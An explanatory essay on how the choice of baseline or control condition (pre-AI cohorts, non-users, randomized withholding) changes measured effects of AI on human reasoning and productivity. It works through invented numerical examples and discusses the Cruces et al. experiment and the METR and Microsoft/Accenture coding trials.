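# Choosing the baseline when measuring how AI affects human reasoning

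## What a baseline is and why three common ones disagree

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human reasoning measure something about people who use AI, such as their exam marks, the quality of their essays, the accuracy of their diagnoses, or the strength of their beliefs. They then compare it with the same measurement under another condition, called the baseline. The baseline might be a class of students from before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, today's students who don't use chatbots, or people randomly assigned not to use them. In most of this research, "AI" means a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and writes answers to what users type.

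The choice of baseline matters because two careful teams can give the same students the same test, do the arithmetic correctly, and still get results of opposite sign. Once we define an effect, a few invented numbers can show how this happens.

### The outcome nobody observes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives a definition that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. (Jerzy Neyman had used the same idea for randomized experiments in 1923.) Take one person, $u$, one cause, $t$, and an alternative to it, $c$. Write $Y_t(u)$ for the result this person would get under $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for the result the same person would get under $c$. The effect of $t$ on that person is the difference:

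$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one, and then takes a test. The child has two possible scores, but only one can be observed because the child can't repeat the same year in the other program. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and it also applies to a student who spends a year with a chatbot. The missing outcome is the counterfactual, which in studies of AI is what the same person would have done or become with a different exposure to AI.

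People tend to leave out $c$ when they talk about AI, but Holland insists that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". A year with a chatbot has one effect relative to a year with a textbook and another relative to a year with a private tutor. We therefore can't answer whether AI makes people worse at thinking until we specify what we are comparing it with.

Holland avoids the problem by measuring the average effect instead of each individual's. The average effect is $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, the mean result if everybody had the treatment minus the mean result if nobody did. A researcher can estimate the first mean from people with AI and the second from different people without it, so nobody has to be observed in both conditions. This works only if the people without AI score, on average, what the people with AI would have scored without it.

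### Three groups that can stand in for it

A pre-AI cohort is a comparable group from before the tool existed. It is appealing because nobody in it could have used AI. Using it as a baseline requires two of Holland's assumptions. Temporal stability means that the result without the treatment does not depend on when it is measured. Unit homogeneity means that different people would respond alike, though for averages it is enough that the two cohorts would respond alike on the whole. If the exam has become harder, admissions have become looser, or a pandemic has closed schools in between, the old cohort no longer gives the right number, and readers can't tell this from the scores alone.

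Comparing users with non-users avoids the calendar problem, because both groups live through the same years. But people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their scores. A difference in scores that comes from who is in each group, rather than from AI, is a selection effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on AI and human performance, calls the selection bias from voluntary adoption "severe".

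In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. Among participants who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree, 77% had used AI before, compared with 68% of those with less education. In the group that worked without AI, the more educated participants also scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation is the usual unit for the spread of scores). So if a survey simply compared AI users with non-users in this population, some of the effect of education would look like an effect of AI.

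In randomized withholding, chance decides who goes without AI. Because the assignment doesn't depend on schooling, motivation or anything else about a person, the two groups in a large enough sample match on average in everything, including things nobody thought to measure. Holland calls this assumption independence, meaning that the condition a person ends up in is statistically unrelated to how that person would do in either condition. Chance can also decide task by task instead of person by person, as in the coding trials of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The drawbacks are that an experiment covers only the people who agreed to take part, for as long as it ran, and that the people assigned to go without AI must actually do so.

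### One cohort and three answers

Suppose a university gives every cohort the same test, which students take without AI. A cohort from before chatbots averaged 70. Changes unrelated to AI, such as lost teaching time in local schools, would by themselves have lowered the average for today's cohort to 67. Half of today's students use AI. They are the stronger half and would have averaged 70 if they had never used it, while the other half average 64. Using AI lowers the users' average by 4 points, to 66.

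| Group | Average if nobody had used AI | Average on the actual test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cohort | 70 | 70 |
| Today's adopters | 70 | 66 |
| Today's non-users | 64 | 64 |
| Today's whole cohort | 67 | 65 |

AI users score 66 and non-users 64, so users do better by 2 points. Today's cohort scores 65 and the earlier one scored 70, a fall of 5 points. If researchers had withheld AI from the start from a random half of the students who wanted it, the students with AI would have scored 66 and those without it 70, a loss of 4 points.

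Only the experiment recovers the 4-point effect built into the example. The half denied AI would otherwise have used it, so their score of 70 is what the students who used AI would have scored without it.

Holland has an equation for the 2-point advantage. He calls the raw gap between two groups the prima facie effect and splits it into the true effect plus whatever gap would have existed anyway:

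$$\text{users} - \text{non-users} = \text{effect of AI} + (\text{users had they gone without} - \text{non-users})$$

With the numbers above, $+2 = -4 + 6$. Without AI, the adopters would have scored 6 points higher than the others, but AI lowered their scores by 4, leaving a difference of 2. Holland derives the equation for an effect that is the same for everybody. Where effects vary, the first term on the right is the average effect on the people who used AI, which is the effect at issue here. A selection effect reverses the sign whenever it is larger than the effect of AI and points the other way.

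The fall of 5 breaks down differently. Three of the points are the drop from 70 to 67 that would have happened without chatbots, and the other 2 are the adopters' loss of 4 averaged over a cohort in which only half use AI. The comparison therefore includes a decline that AI did not cause and dilutes AI's effect on adopters. The result is close to the adopters' loss of 4 only because these two errors happen to nearly cancel. Had the unrelated changes raised scores by 3 points instead, today's cohort would have averaged 71, and the comparison would have shown a gain of 1.

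Randomizing the whole cohort, not only the students who want AI, gives another figure. The students with permission to use it would average 65, because half of them would ignore it, and the students without permission would average 67. The gap of −2 is the intent-to-treat effect, which *Principles and Guidelines* defines as the average effect of assignment to a condition whether or not people take it up. Dividing it by the share who take it up, one half, gives back −4, the effect among people who comply with their assignment. The −2 might matter more to a dean considering a license for everyone, and the −4 might matter more to a student deciding whether to use AI.

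Often nobody can randomize. For those cases *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several fallbacks, among them difference-in-differences, on condition that researchers discuss the assumptions it needs. The method takes the change over time in a group with much exposure to AI and subtracts the change over the same period in a group with less:

$$(\text{exposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{exposed}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{less exposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{less exposed}_{\text{before}})$$

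Subtracting each group's earlier average from its current one removes fixed differences between the groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes shocks that hit both equally. Suppose that in the earlier cohort the kind of student who would now adopt AI averaged 73 and the other kind 67. The estimate is then $(66 - 73) - (64 - 67) = -4$, which is correct. But if the earlier averages were 71 and 69, which still makes 70 overall, the estimate is $(66 - 71) - (64 - 69) = 0$, and AI appears to have no effect. In this second case, the unrelated troubles lowered the non-users' average by 5 points and the adopters' by only 1, which hid the whole effect of AI. The method assumes that without AI both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so data from earlier years can make this assumption plausible but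 cannot prove it.

### Performance with AI and skill without it

All those scores came from an unaided test, which everyone takes without AI. If the adopters had taken the test with a chatbot open, they might have scored 85, and a researcher using the same baseline would have reported a gain of 15 points. That gain would be in assisted performance, which is the quality or speed of work done while AI is available. Unaided and assisted performance are both legitimate things to measure, and they differ most when the tool can do the task by itself.

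Cruces and colleagues measured the same people's performance during a task, when some had AI, and afterwards, when nobody did. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss with a short report attached, and had to reply with a diagnosis of the business's problems and a proposal for fixing them. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.242 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.834. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same case without the assistant, including one about the root cause of the problems. Without the assistant, participants who had worked with AI were ahead by 0.171 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.071 among the more educated, though the smaller difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

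The two tests differ in content and scale, so it means little that the gain on the second was a seventh of the gain on the first. The follow-up also doesn't show that anyone learned to solve business problems, since it asked about a case that participants had finished minutes before. Cruces and colleagues recognize this and describe gains that "carry over", avoiding the word learning. For this task and over these few minutes, the experiment does rule out that people who had the assistant came away on average knowing much less about the case than people who had worked alone. A sizable set of trials now tests more durable knowledge, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys those that compare AI access with a no-AI control on unassisted assessments.

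Even a randomized experiment can include comparisons that were not randomized. Cruces and colleagues also split the participants who had AI by how much help they asked for and how long they spent on the task. Among heavy users of the assistant, those who took their time scored 0.732 standard deviations higher on the follow-up than participants who used it little and hurried, while those who rushed scored 0.065 higher. Participants chose their own pace, so this gap may not show that sustained effort turns AI help into understanding. Those who worked slowly with the assistant may have been people who would have remembered more anyway. The difference remained after the team adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these measures how much a person cared about the task. The team rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

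### Baselines that move or leak

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baselines" in a 1995 article on how his colleagues judged changes in fish stocks. Each generation treated the stocks it had first known as natural and measured decline from there. This left out earlier losses, so a long collapse looked like a series of small ones. In studies of AI, a shifting baseline is a reference condition that changes over time, so later comparisons measure something different from earlier ones. If the university in the example retires its old records and starts measuring from today's average of 65, and the next cohort also scores 65, it will find no change, because the adopters' 4 points are in both averages and cancel out.

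Contamination is AI use by people assigned to work without it. Cruces and colleagues told all participants not to consult outside sources, and their platform recorded when someone left the page and saved each answer every minute. In the group without the assistant, 31% left the page at least once. There was direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the group, such as a stray piece of chatbot conversation in the text, and another 7% had an answer that grew by a suspiciously large block of words between two snapshots, which gives an estimated contamination rate of 13%. This could well be an undercount, since a participant who read a chatbot's answer off a phone and typed it in would have left no trace.

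Contamination usually pulls a result toward zero, whether the effect is positive or negative. If 13% of the students denied AI in the university example had secretly used it, and each had scored 4 points lower as a result, their group would have averaged 69.5 instead of 70, and the measured loss would have shrunk from 4 points to about 3.5. Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative for this reason. Among the less educated, 81% of the people with the assistant used it and an estimated 11% of the people without it used some AI, a difference of 70 percentage points. Dividing the gain of 1.242 standard deviations by 0.70 suggests that actual use, as opposed to access, produced a gain closer to 1.8 standard deviations, though this correction depends on how accurately AI use was detected.

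Spillover occurs when AI affects people who do not use it. If half the class hands in polished homework, the teacher may move on too fast for the other half, or the users may stop coming to the study group. Suppose this lowers the non-users' score by 2 points, to 62. Users now lead them by 4 points instead of 2, so AI looks better because it has done more harm. A randomized trial within a single classroom has the same problem, since students without AI sit next to students who have it. Where people influence one another, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomizing whole groups, such as classes or teams, so that everyone in a group either has AI or does not.

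Never having had AI is also different from losing it. Holland lists an assumption he calls causal transience, which is that an earlier exposure has no lasting effect on a person that would change a later measurement. This is more plausible for a light switch than for a student. Suppose the adopters' 4-point loss builds up over two years of use, and a term without AI wins back 1 point. If an experimenter then takes AI away from a random half of them for one term, the students who keep it will average 66 and those who lose it will average 67. The trial is sound, but it measures a removal effect, the difference made by taking AI away from people already used to it. That 1-point difference understates the effect of two years of AI on these students by three quarters. The error can also go the other way, if people who have arranged their work around a tool struggle for a while without it.

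Italy's ban on ChatGPT removed access to the tool nationwide. Cruces and colleagues summarize a 2024 study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which applied difference-in-differences to software developers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that more experienced developers' productivity advantage grew after the ban took effect. The study measured developers who had just lost the tool, and those who had never had it might have found other ways to keep up.

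### Where a group without AI is hard to find

Much of what researchers know about these problems is never published, so for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run, or were then running, experiments on how language models change human performance. They approached 53 people and held the interviews in July and August 2025. The field calls these experiments "human uplift studies", which Paskov and colleagues consider a misnomer because some find no uplift. Fifteen of the 16 experiments discussed were randomized, and the median sample was 110 people. The interviewees were mostly American and only one worked for an AI company, so the results show which difficulties practitioners have encountered, but not how common each one is.

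Choosing a control condition was one of the central difficulties. A drug trial can give its control group a placebo, but a language model, the interviewees pointed out, is added to a whole set of existing tools rather than replacing one. One expert gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had editors that completed their lines for them, so a study of Copilot has to decide which of the earlier tools the control group keeps. Some studies allow the control group a basic internet search or other non-AI tools, and others provide human experts or different software. Each choice is defensible, and each produces a different effect, as Holland's definition implies. Even a control group limited to internet search may now be exposed to AI, because search pages often contain AI-written answers.

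The control group is also harder to police than in medicine. Patients who do not get the trial drug can rarely obtain it on their own, one interviewee remarked, whereas anybody with a browser can find a chatbot. The interviewees' remedies include:

- watching for AI use and excluding people who break the rules
- an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to it without penalty
- restricted laptops or blocked websites
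- separate schedules for the people with and without AI

Paying participants for good results makes an experiment more like real work, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues find the same trade-off between study designs. A long study in a real workplace resembles ordinary AI use but is prone to contamination and spillover, while a short laboratory study reduces these problems but may reveal little about ordinary use.

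They also separate two things that researchers often confuse. They use "control condition" for the comparison group that identifies the effect within one study, and "baseline" for a reference point for comparing the size of effects across studies or over time. (*Principles and Guidelines* notes that researchers also use "baseline" for a measurement of the same people before the treatment, and warns that this cannot replace a randomized control group.) A study with a good control group can still become misleading as the years pass. If an experiment in 2023 compared a chatbot with plain web search, it measured the chatbot's effect relative to plain web search. By the time a reader uses the result to decide something, the realistic alternative may be a free model that is nearly as good. One interviewee worried about the opposite mistake, which is also Pauly's complaint about the fish, and called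 it a "boiling frog" problem: if researchers keep updating the reference point, each new tool adds only a little to the last, and nobody notices how much people's capabilities have changed in total.

People change along with the tools. An interviewee from the AI company expected a complete novice to get little out of a chatbot at first, but to do much better after six months of practice. Another said that even the same participants would perform differently if a study were repeated after half a year, just because they would be more used to language models.

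The interviewees propose that researchers state which technology or way of working the AI displaces. In common settings, such as academic research or professional services, they suggest the field could agree on a standard bundle of tools for the control group, so that results from different teams are comparable. They also say the baseline should match the decision that the result is supposed to inform. One interviewee added that companies tend to release new tools in stages but mostly miss the chance to study their effects this way. If server capacity or geography determines who gets access first, rather than users' eagerness, the people still waiting make a decent comparison group.

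*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for reporting results, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the counterfactual and the period. For the experiment in the university example, it would read: "Among students who wanted to use AI, being assigned to have it lowered scores on an unaided test by 4 points, compared with never having had it, over their time at the university." The 2-point lead of users over non-users does not fit this template, because nobody assigned those students to have AI or go without it.

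## Coding trials that withhold AI at random

Programming suits randomized experiments because the work comes in small, named tasks, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. Researchers can randomly choose which tasks a programmer does without AI, or which programmers go without AI altogether. METR has run two trials that randomize tasks. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company randomized people two or three years earlier and had quite different problems.

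### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first METR trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source software, which has public code that outsiders can help improve. They knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had demanding reviewers. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

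Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip marked each task as AI allowed or AI disallowed. On allowed tasks, developers could use any tools or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On disallowed tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still use ordinary search engines, some of which use AI internally. They typically recorded their screens so METR could check whether they followed the rules. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

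The order of these steps matters. Since the developers had defined each task before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look productive by chopping a job into more pieces. The disallowed tasks also show how long the allowed ones would have taken without AI, apart from the luck of the draw. Becker and colleagues define the effect as a percentage change in time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

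$S$ is positive if tasks took longer when developers could use AI, and negative if they took less time. An $S$ of −50% means tasks took half as long, and +100% means they took twice as long. The team adjusted the estimate for how long each developer had expected a task to take without AI, to reduce the effect of one condition getting harder tasks by chance.

The developers took an estimated 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

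The baseline is demanding because it consists of developers working on code they have known for years, which they can do unusually fast without AI. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the setting that might account for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other nine. They warn that the result doesn't imply that AI is useless in other realistic settings, or that later models won't speed up the same developers.

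The confidence interval doesn't cover that kind of difference, because it mostly reflects chance variation within one trial. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted in 2026, models how the result might change if others repeated the experiment with different people, projects and methods. It uses the typical disagreement between trials of the same question in databases of medical and economic experiments. Allowing for that much disagreement, the probability that AI of that period slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Because the analysis includes only one programming trial, the amount of disagreement comes entirely from those databases, and medicine may be a poor guide to programming. Still, that range is a better summary of what 16 developers can tell us about developers in general than a flat statement that AI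 slows them down.

### A second trial that developers avoided

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and explains why the researchers didn't trust them. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

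| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean less time with AI. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take a returning developer 82 minutes with it and a new developer 96. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

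The 19% slowdown and the later 18% speedup in the table each come from a randomized comparison, but the change between them does not, so it isn't a reliable measure of how AI's effect on these developers changed. The later figure includes only developers who were willing to return, and they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay. METR (2026) does think that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but bases this mainly on conversations with participants and calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

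The main problem was that more developers refused to join or continue because they no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. One veteran of the first trial was torn between helping METR update its data and wanting to use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people, though it believes higher expectations of AI mattered more. The trial therefore lacked the developers who expected the most from AI.

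Those who did join could keep tasks off the list, and 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had left some out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

Some developers also submitted tasks and then failed to finish them when the coin flip disallowed AI. One finished none of his disallowed tasks. These abandoned tasks drop out of one condition only, so the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer alike. Holding tasks back doesn't cause this problem, because a task that is never submitted doesn't reach the coin flip, and the trial can still give the right answer for the tasks that do.

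Suppose a batch of tasks all look the same beforehand. Without AI, half take one hour and half take five, for an average of three. AI shortens every task by 40%, so the average with AI is 1.8 hours. If developers give up on half of the five-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the disallowed tasks they finish average about 2.3 hours, and the apparent saving falls to 23%. Adjusting for forecasts wouldn't help, because nobody could tell the long tasks from the short ones in advance.

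Measuring time had also become harder. By late 2025 many developers used agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step jobs by themselves, and did something else while the agent worked. Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes for a task that would take its user 50 minutes by hand, and the user spends 15 of those 60 minutes giving instructions and checking the code. Logging the whole hour would show a 20% increase in time with AI, while logging only the 15 minutes would show a 70% reduction. METR relied on developers' own reports of time spent, and some told METR that such work was hard to report. METR considered this a smaller problem than the missing people and tasks. It took the same view of some developers' remarks that AI changed the quality of their code or which tasks they took on.

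### How far holding back tasks can move the result

A made-up example shows how much selection can distort the measured saving. A developer has 100 tasks, each taking an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 50 routine tasks and 60% on the other 50, which suit it well. The whole list takes 100 hours without AI and 65 with it, so the true average saving is 35%.

Now the developer holds back 80% of the well-suited tasks, leaving 50 routine ones and 10 well-suited ones. These take 60 hours without AI and 49 with it. A trial large enough to remove chance would find a saving of about 18%, half the true figure, even if everybody obeyed the coin flip and logged every minute correctly. The result depends on the share held back:

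| Well-suited tasks held back | Saving found in the trial |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

AI helps with every task in this example, so holding back tasks can't make the trial show a loss. If AI instead made the routine tasks take 10% longer and still saved 60% on the well-suited ones, the true average would be a saving of 25%. But with 90% of the well-suited tasks held back, the trial would show AI slowing the developer down by about 4%.

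We can't tell from METR's survey which row of the table is closest to its trial, because the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back any tasks at all. A developer who kept one task off a list of 20 counts as much as one who kept off most of them. METR judges that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. In the example, holding back 80% of the well-suited tasks removes 40% of all tasks, which would be a large share.

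The argument also requires that AI really saves more time on the missing tasks, not just that developers believe it does. After the first trial, that isn't safe to assume. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, estimates a time saving of 6% across all the tasks in the second trial. The estimate is 12% for tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, 5% for the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

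So the forecasts pointed in the right direction, but the difference was modest. It is also less reliable than it looks, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that produced a larger gap, and the analysis focuses on estimates without measuring their uncertainty. TFD then calculated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that those missing resembled the high end of what the trial observed. TFD chose inputs that lean toward large savings, and presents the figure as a rough exploration, not a best guess.

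If the missing half of the tasks were like the submitted ones with large forecast savings, the true average saving would be 9% instead of 6%. It would be 35% only if AI saved 64% of the time on the missing tasks. That is possible, since finishing a job in 2 hours instead of 20 is a 90% saving. But developers kept jobs like that out of the trial, and the only evidence on them is what developers report.

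### What lost practice would do

METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI, because selection hides benefits. Judging from the trial's design, the estimate could instead overstate the benefit, though METR doesn't report finding this.

In a task-level trial, developers serve as their own comparison group. By late 2025 many of them were used to AI, and they may have worked more slowly without it than if they had never had it. They may have forgotten commands they once typed from memory, or stopped maintaining the scripts and notes they used to rely on. The trial would then measure a removal effect, and part of the apparent benefit of AI would arise because earlier AI use had slowed their work without it.

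The 60 tasks that the developer in the example submitted take 49 hours with AI. Without it, they would take 60 hours for someone who has never used AI, so the saving is 18%. If lost practice makes unaided work take 10% longer, the tasks would take 66 hours without AI, and the measured saving would be 26%. If it makes unaided work take 25% longer, they would take 75 hours, and the measured saving would be 35%. This matches the true average for all 100 tasks, but only because two errors cancel. If lost practice slowed unaided work any further, the supposed lower bound would be higher than the true average.

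Nobody has measured how large this effect is in METR's trial. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That could mean the developer had lost practice, or only that unaided work now felt slower. The ten returning developers worked without AI in both trials, but on different tasks, so a change in their unaided times wouldn't show whether they had lost practice. A company that wants to know what would happen if its AI supplier went down needs the removal effect, including lost practice. Measuring what AI has done for programmers since they adopted it requires a comparison with programmers who never did, which METR's design doesn't include.

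### Withholding a tool that few people knew

When Microsoft began its trial in September 2022, programmers who had never used AI were much easier to find. Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types, had been open to the public for only three months, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyze this trial and two others in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The companies ran the trials to help them decide whether to adopt Copilot. Two of the six authors work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker, GitHub. The journal *Management Science* has since published the paper with the same main result.

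All three companies randomized access by developer or by team. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers. Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia and gave them training. The third firm, an electronics manufacturer that Cui and colleagues don't name, invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order over about six weeks. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before accepting.

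This design avoids METR's worst problem because developers didn't submit tasks for the experiment, so they couldn't hold any back. The researchers could count whatever passed through the company's code system. At Microsoft, the developers without access received no message about the study, so nobody asked them to give up something they wanted.

Comparing different developers gives a noisier estimate than comparing each developer's own tasks. When METR compares a developer's allowed tasks with the same developer's disallowed ones, differences between people largely cancel out. A comparison between people has to average over those differences, which are large. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks. Even with 4,867 developers in the final analysis, the estimated gain of 26.08% has a standard error of 10.3 points. The standard error measures how much an estimate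 tends to vary by chance, and going about two standard errors in each direction gives a range from about 6% to 46%.

A count of pull requests can also rise because people split the same work into more pieces, an objection that Becker and colleagues raise against several earlier studies. If hours and task size stayed the same, completing 26% more tasks a week would mean spending about 21% less time on each task, or −21% on METR's scale.

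That doesn't contradict METR's +19%. Copilot in 2022 and 2023 completed lines of code, while Cursor in 2025 could search and edit whole projects, and METR's developers had long experience with the code they worked on. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently increased their output by 27% to 39% on three measures, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%, though the estimates are too noisy to establish that the two groups differ. The baselines also differ. Accenture and the third firm ran their trials after the release of ChatGPT, and random assignment controlled access only to Copilot, so some developers without it may have been getting help from chatbots.

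### Being offered AI and using it

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by then AI coding tools were becoming well known, and developers in the control group began asking for Copilot. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, and gave them access. For most of the trial, then, the comparison was mainly between two groups of people working without Copilot.

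At Microsoft, the offer of Copilot raised completed pull requests by 3.91% over the first 29 weeks, which is the intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of actual use, Cui and colleagues in essence divide this figure by the difference in take-up between the two groups, and get 22.19%. The ratio of the two estimates implies that take-up differed by about 18 percentage points on average. By the end of the 29 weeks, 44% of the developers with access had tried Copilot, but most had signed up late, so the difference was far smaller for much of the period. Dividing by the final 44% would give an effect of only 9%. At Accenture, training and encouragement led developers to start using Copilot sooner. The offer raised completed pull requests there by 9.41%, and the estimated effect of use is 18.65%, which implies an average difference in take-up of about 50 points.

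The division makes the estimate larger but no more certain. Microsoft's 3.91% has a standard error of 3.83, and the 22.19% has a standard error of 22.02. Each estimate is about as large as its standard error, so neither is distinguishable from no effect. The headline gain of 26% is more precise because Cui and colleagues add the third firm and later months, and give more weight to periods with a bigger difference in take-up. In those later months, the control groups had access to Copilot but still used it less.

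Dividing also assumes that an offer has no effect on people who don't take it up. Accenture asked managers to promote Copilot to their teams, and some developers may have worked harder because their manager was paying attention. In that case, dividing would double the manager's effect and count it as Copilot's.

The result also describes only the people whom the offer persuaded to sign up. The average developer would gain less if those who expected to benefit most were quickest to sign up, but more if the people who answered the email did little coding. Cui and colleagues suggest that Accenture's developers may have adopted Copilot partly to satisfy their managers, while Microsoft's had more freedom to decide based on how much they expected to benefit, which might be one reason for the higher estimate at Microsoft.

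A manager buying licenses, like the dean in the university example, would normally want to know the effect of offering the tool. But Cui and colleagues caution against predicting later take-up from take-up in a new tool's first months, and they think the effect of using the tool may be the better guide now that coding assistants are common.

They also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, as somebody without a randomized trial would have to. It compares how developers' output changed when they started using Copilot with how it changed over the same weeks among developers who hadn't started. Only the baseline differs from the randomized estimate; the people, period and outcome are the same. The table gives the gain in pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

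| Company | Baseline set by random assignment | Baseline set by who chose to adopt, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% (13) | +8% (2) |
| Accenture | +18% (19) | +53% (9) |
| Third firm | +54% (43) | +2% (2) |
| Combined | +26% (10) | +6% (2) |

The estimates in the right-hand column look far more precise, but the one for Accenture is three times the randomized estimate and the one for Microsoft is less than a third of it. Some of this difference is chance, since the randomized estimates are so uncertain, and the columns also cover somewhat different sets of users. But the small standard errors on the right don't account for the fact that people may start using a tool when their work is changing anyway. The estimate will be too high if developers tend to start using Copilot at the beginning of a busy stretch of coding, or too low if they tend to start just before a month of meetings.

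Most studies since then have had to rely on adoption of this sort. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It finds that the tools raised coding productivity but that the gains only partly reached the firms' output, and it identifies slower code review as the bottleneck for agents.

The randomized estimate has its own weakness, which is that it rests on few trials. Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% drop in output, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Nobody had recorded when the control group began using Copilot, so Cui and colleagues leave this trial out of their main estimate. Including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

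### Experiments for people who won't give up AI

METR lists switching to randomization by developer among its options. This would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but volunteers would then face an even chance of doing all their tasks without AI. METR expects this design to drive away more of the AI enthusiasts and give a noisier estimate. Microsoft could randomize by developer in 2022 because its control group knew little about what AI could do for them.

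METR also considers shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. This seems the most direct remedy for refusals, since someone who won't spend months doing half their work by hand may agree to a well-paid week of it. But it doesn't address lost practice, and it might make that problem worse. If unaided skill comes back after a few weeks of practice, a one-week trial measures people before they have recovered it.

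Other proposed methods don't withhold AI at random. Records of what programmers do can show how widely AI is used (METR reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes roughly 4% of the code updates on GitHub), but not what the same programmers would have produced without it. Questionnaires rely on people imagining how they would have done without AI, and in a May survey by METR (2026) the median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast. Tests of agents working alone measure what the software can do, which may be quite different from how much a person gains by having it.

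METR's assessment of Anthropic, conducted between August and October 2026, was non-experimental. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The baseline is Anthropic's own past, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed at the company. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can do little to check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

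The remaining proposal is to give everybody the same task. Participants can't hold back a task that the researchers have chosen, and the work is identical in both conditions. METR avoided this design in 2025 with good reason. Earlier experiments had measured large gains on artificial tasks, such as writing a very simple web server, that are unlike most of what programmers do and may closely resemble the AI's training examples.

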